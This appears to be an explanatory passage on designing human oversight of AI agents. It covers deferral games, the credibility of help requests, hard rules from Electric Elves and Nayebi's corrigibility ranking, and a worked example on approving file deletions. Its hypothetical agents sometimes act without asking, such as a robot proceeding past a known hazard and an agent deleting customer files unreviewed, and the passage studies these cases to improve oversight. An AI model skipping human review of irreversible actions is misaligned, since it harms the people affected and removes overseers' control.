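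If the agent always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The agent does better if it waits only when it has new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is −1. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 on average.

The agent could do better still by telling the user which code it has. The user would then run the code only when it matched the system, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal. But they also give cases where partial improvements, such as a better-informed user or an agent that can send one more message, make it optimal for the agent to defer less. The expected result improves in these cases, but a designer who wanted more human control would get less of it.

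An agent's request for help can itself be evidence of a hazard. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a rack at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way, so the move is worth −840 on average, compared with 430 on a sound rack. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the move worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the operator learns nothing from being asked, they will let the robot continue. Asking would then only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

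If the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the robot whenever it asks. Tong concludes that requests should be credible, or rare enough to be informative. With these figures, the operator stops the robot only if the chance of a hazard is above 34%. If the robot asked about every hazard but also about more than 84% of sound racks, the chance of a hazard after a request would be below 34%, and the operator would let the robot proceed. Too many requests can therefore make human control useless even if the operator never gets tired.

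### Rules the agent can't outweigh

A fixed rule takes some decisions out of the agent's calculation. In Electric Elves, the office system that moved meetings, users could forbid or require certain states and actions for their agents. Some users forbade moving meetings to lunchtime. A user who always made the decisions while in the office could forbid the agent to do anything but ask during that time.

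A rule about one state can restrict the agent much earlier. Suppose a user forbids the agent to schedule meetings at noon or to announce that the user won't attend. If an 11:45 meeting is due to start and the user is missing, the agent can only delay the meeting to noon or make the announcement. Both break a rule, so the agent has to avoid this situation. It therefore can't move an 11:30 meeting to 11:45 if the user might still be missing then. Scerri and colleagues built this backward reasoning into the planner and proved that it works.

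Their planner compares policies first by whether they could ever break a prohibition, then by which requirements they are certain to meet, and only then by expected utility, so no expected gain can justify breaking a rule. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority by default, and the system can warn the user. A requirement counts as met only if the agent is sure to meet it within a fixed number of steps. Users can therefore require the agent to ask a question but not to get an answer, because it can't be sure that anyone will reply.

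To see how far rules could replace calculation, the researchers merged all the users' rules into a set of ten and applied them to a planner with 2,760 states. The rules eliminated 1,180 states and cut the average number of actions available in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. The logarithm of the number of possible strategies fell by half, and planning took 28% less time. But many strategies remained, and each user had supplied fewer than ten rules, so the agent still had to calculate most of its decisions.

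*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar ranking for a more general agent. Deferring to the human comes first, then keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and finally doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In a single decision, this agent waits for the human whenever it can, no matter how often it expects the human to be wrong.

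An agent like this stays open to correction but isn't necessarily useful. Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other, and that the human is guaranteed to benefit only under further conditions, one of which is that they stop the agent whenever stopping looks better. Tired reviewers often fail to do this. In the file example, an agent that always waited in silence would also give up 0.75 on average.

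Rules like those in Electric Elves can also fail, because the agent decides whether they apply. A rule for when the user is in the office has no effect if the agent wrongly infers that the user is at home. For the most serious actions, it is safer to put the rule outside the agent, for example in a bank's payment system that rejects large transfers without a manager's signature.

### Rules for some actions and calculation for the rest

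Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day in a company's records. Two of them permanently delete customer files, and each deletion has a 2% chance of destroying something the company needs, for a loss of 5,000. The other 198 are routine, and each has a 1% chance of an error that loses 10. Each review costs 1. The reviewer catches 95% of errors when there are very few requests, but the rate falls by 0.4 percentage points with each request that day. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never blocks a good action.

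The agent mistakenly believes that a nightly backup covers the customer files, so it estimates the loss from a bad deletion at 20. It calculates that checking with a human would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for a deletion and at most 0.1 for a routine action, and therefore never asks.

| Policy | Requests a day | Errors caught in reviews | Expected daily loss, including reviews |
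|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calculates everything | 0 | – | 220 |
| Approval for every action | 200 | 15% | 387 |
| Approval for customer-file deletions, calculation for the rest | 2 | 94% | 33 |

The combined policy loses least. The calculating agent loses 200 a day on deletions that a reviewer would nearly always have caught. Requiring approval for everything loses even more, because the reviewer is too tired to catch most of the bad deletions and the reviews themselves add 200 to the loss. Under the combined policy, the reviewer gets only two requests a day and knows that each one is serious.

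An agent with the right figure for the loss would have asked about the same two deletions without any rule. Even if the agent had put only a 1% chance on there being no backup, its expected loss from a deletion would have been about 1.4, enough to make asking worthwhile. The off-switch argument is strongest here, where a small uncertainty about what is at stake leads the agent to ask. But Carey's reply also applies, because an agent that has never considered that the backup might not exist has no such doubt.

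The rule has to cover the right actions. If 100 of the routine actions delete temporary files and the company requires approval for all deletions, the reviewer gets 102 requests and catches only 54% of errors. The daily loss rises to 208, hardly better than with no rule. A rule can also be too narrow. If the agent destroys one of the two files by overwriting it instead of deleting it, the rule doesn't apply, and the loss is 126.

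Mandatory approval is therefore best for actions that are rare, easy to name and impossible to undo. Experience also corrects the agent's estimates for these actions too slowly. At two deletions a day, this agent has about a 45% chance of making no bad deletions in its first 20 days, and the first bad one costs 5,000. Routine errors happen about twice a day and cost 10 each, so the company can soon tell whether the agent's estimates for them are right.
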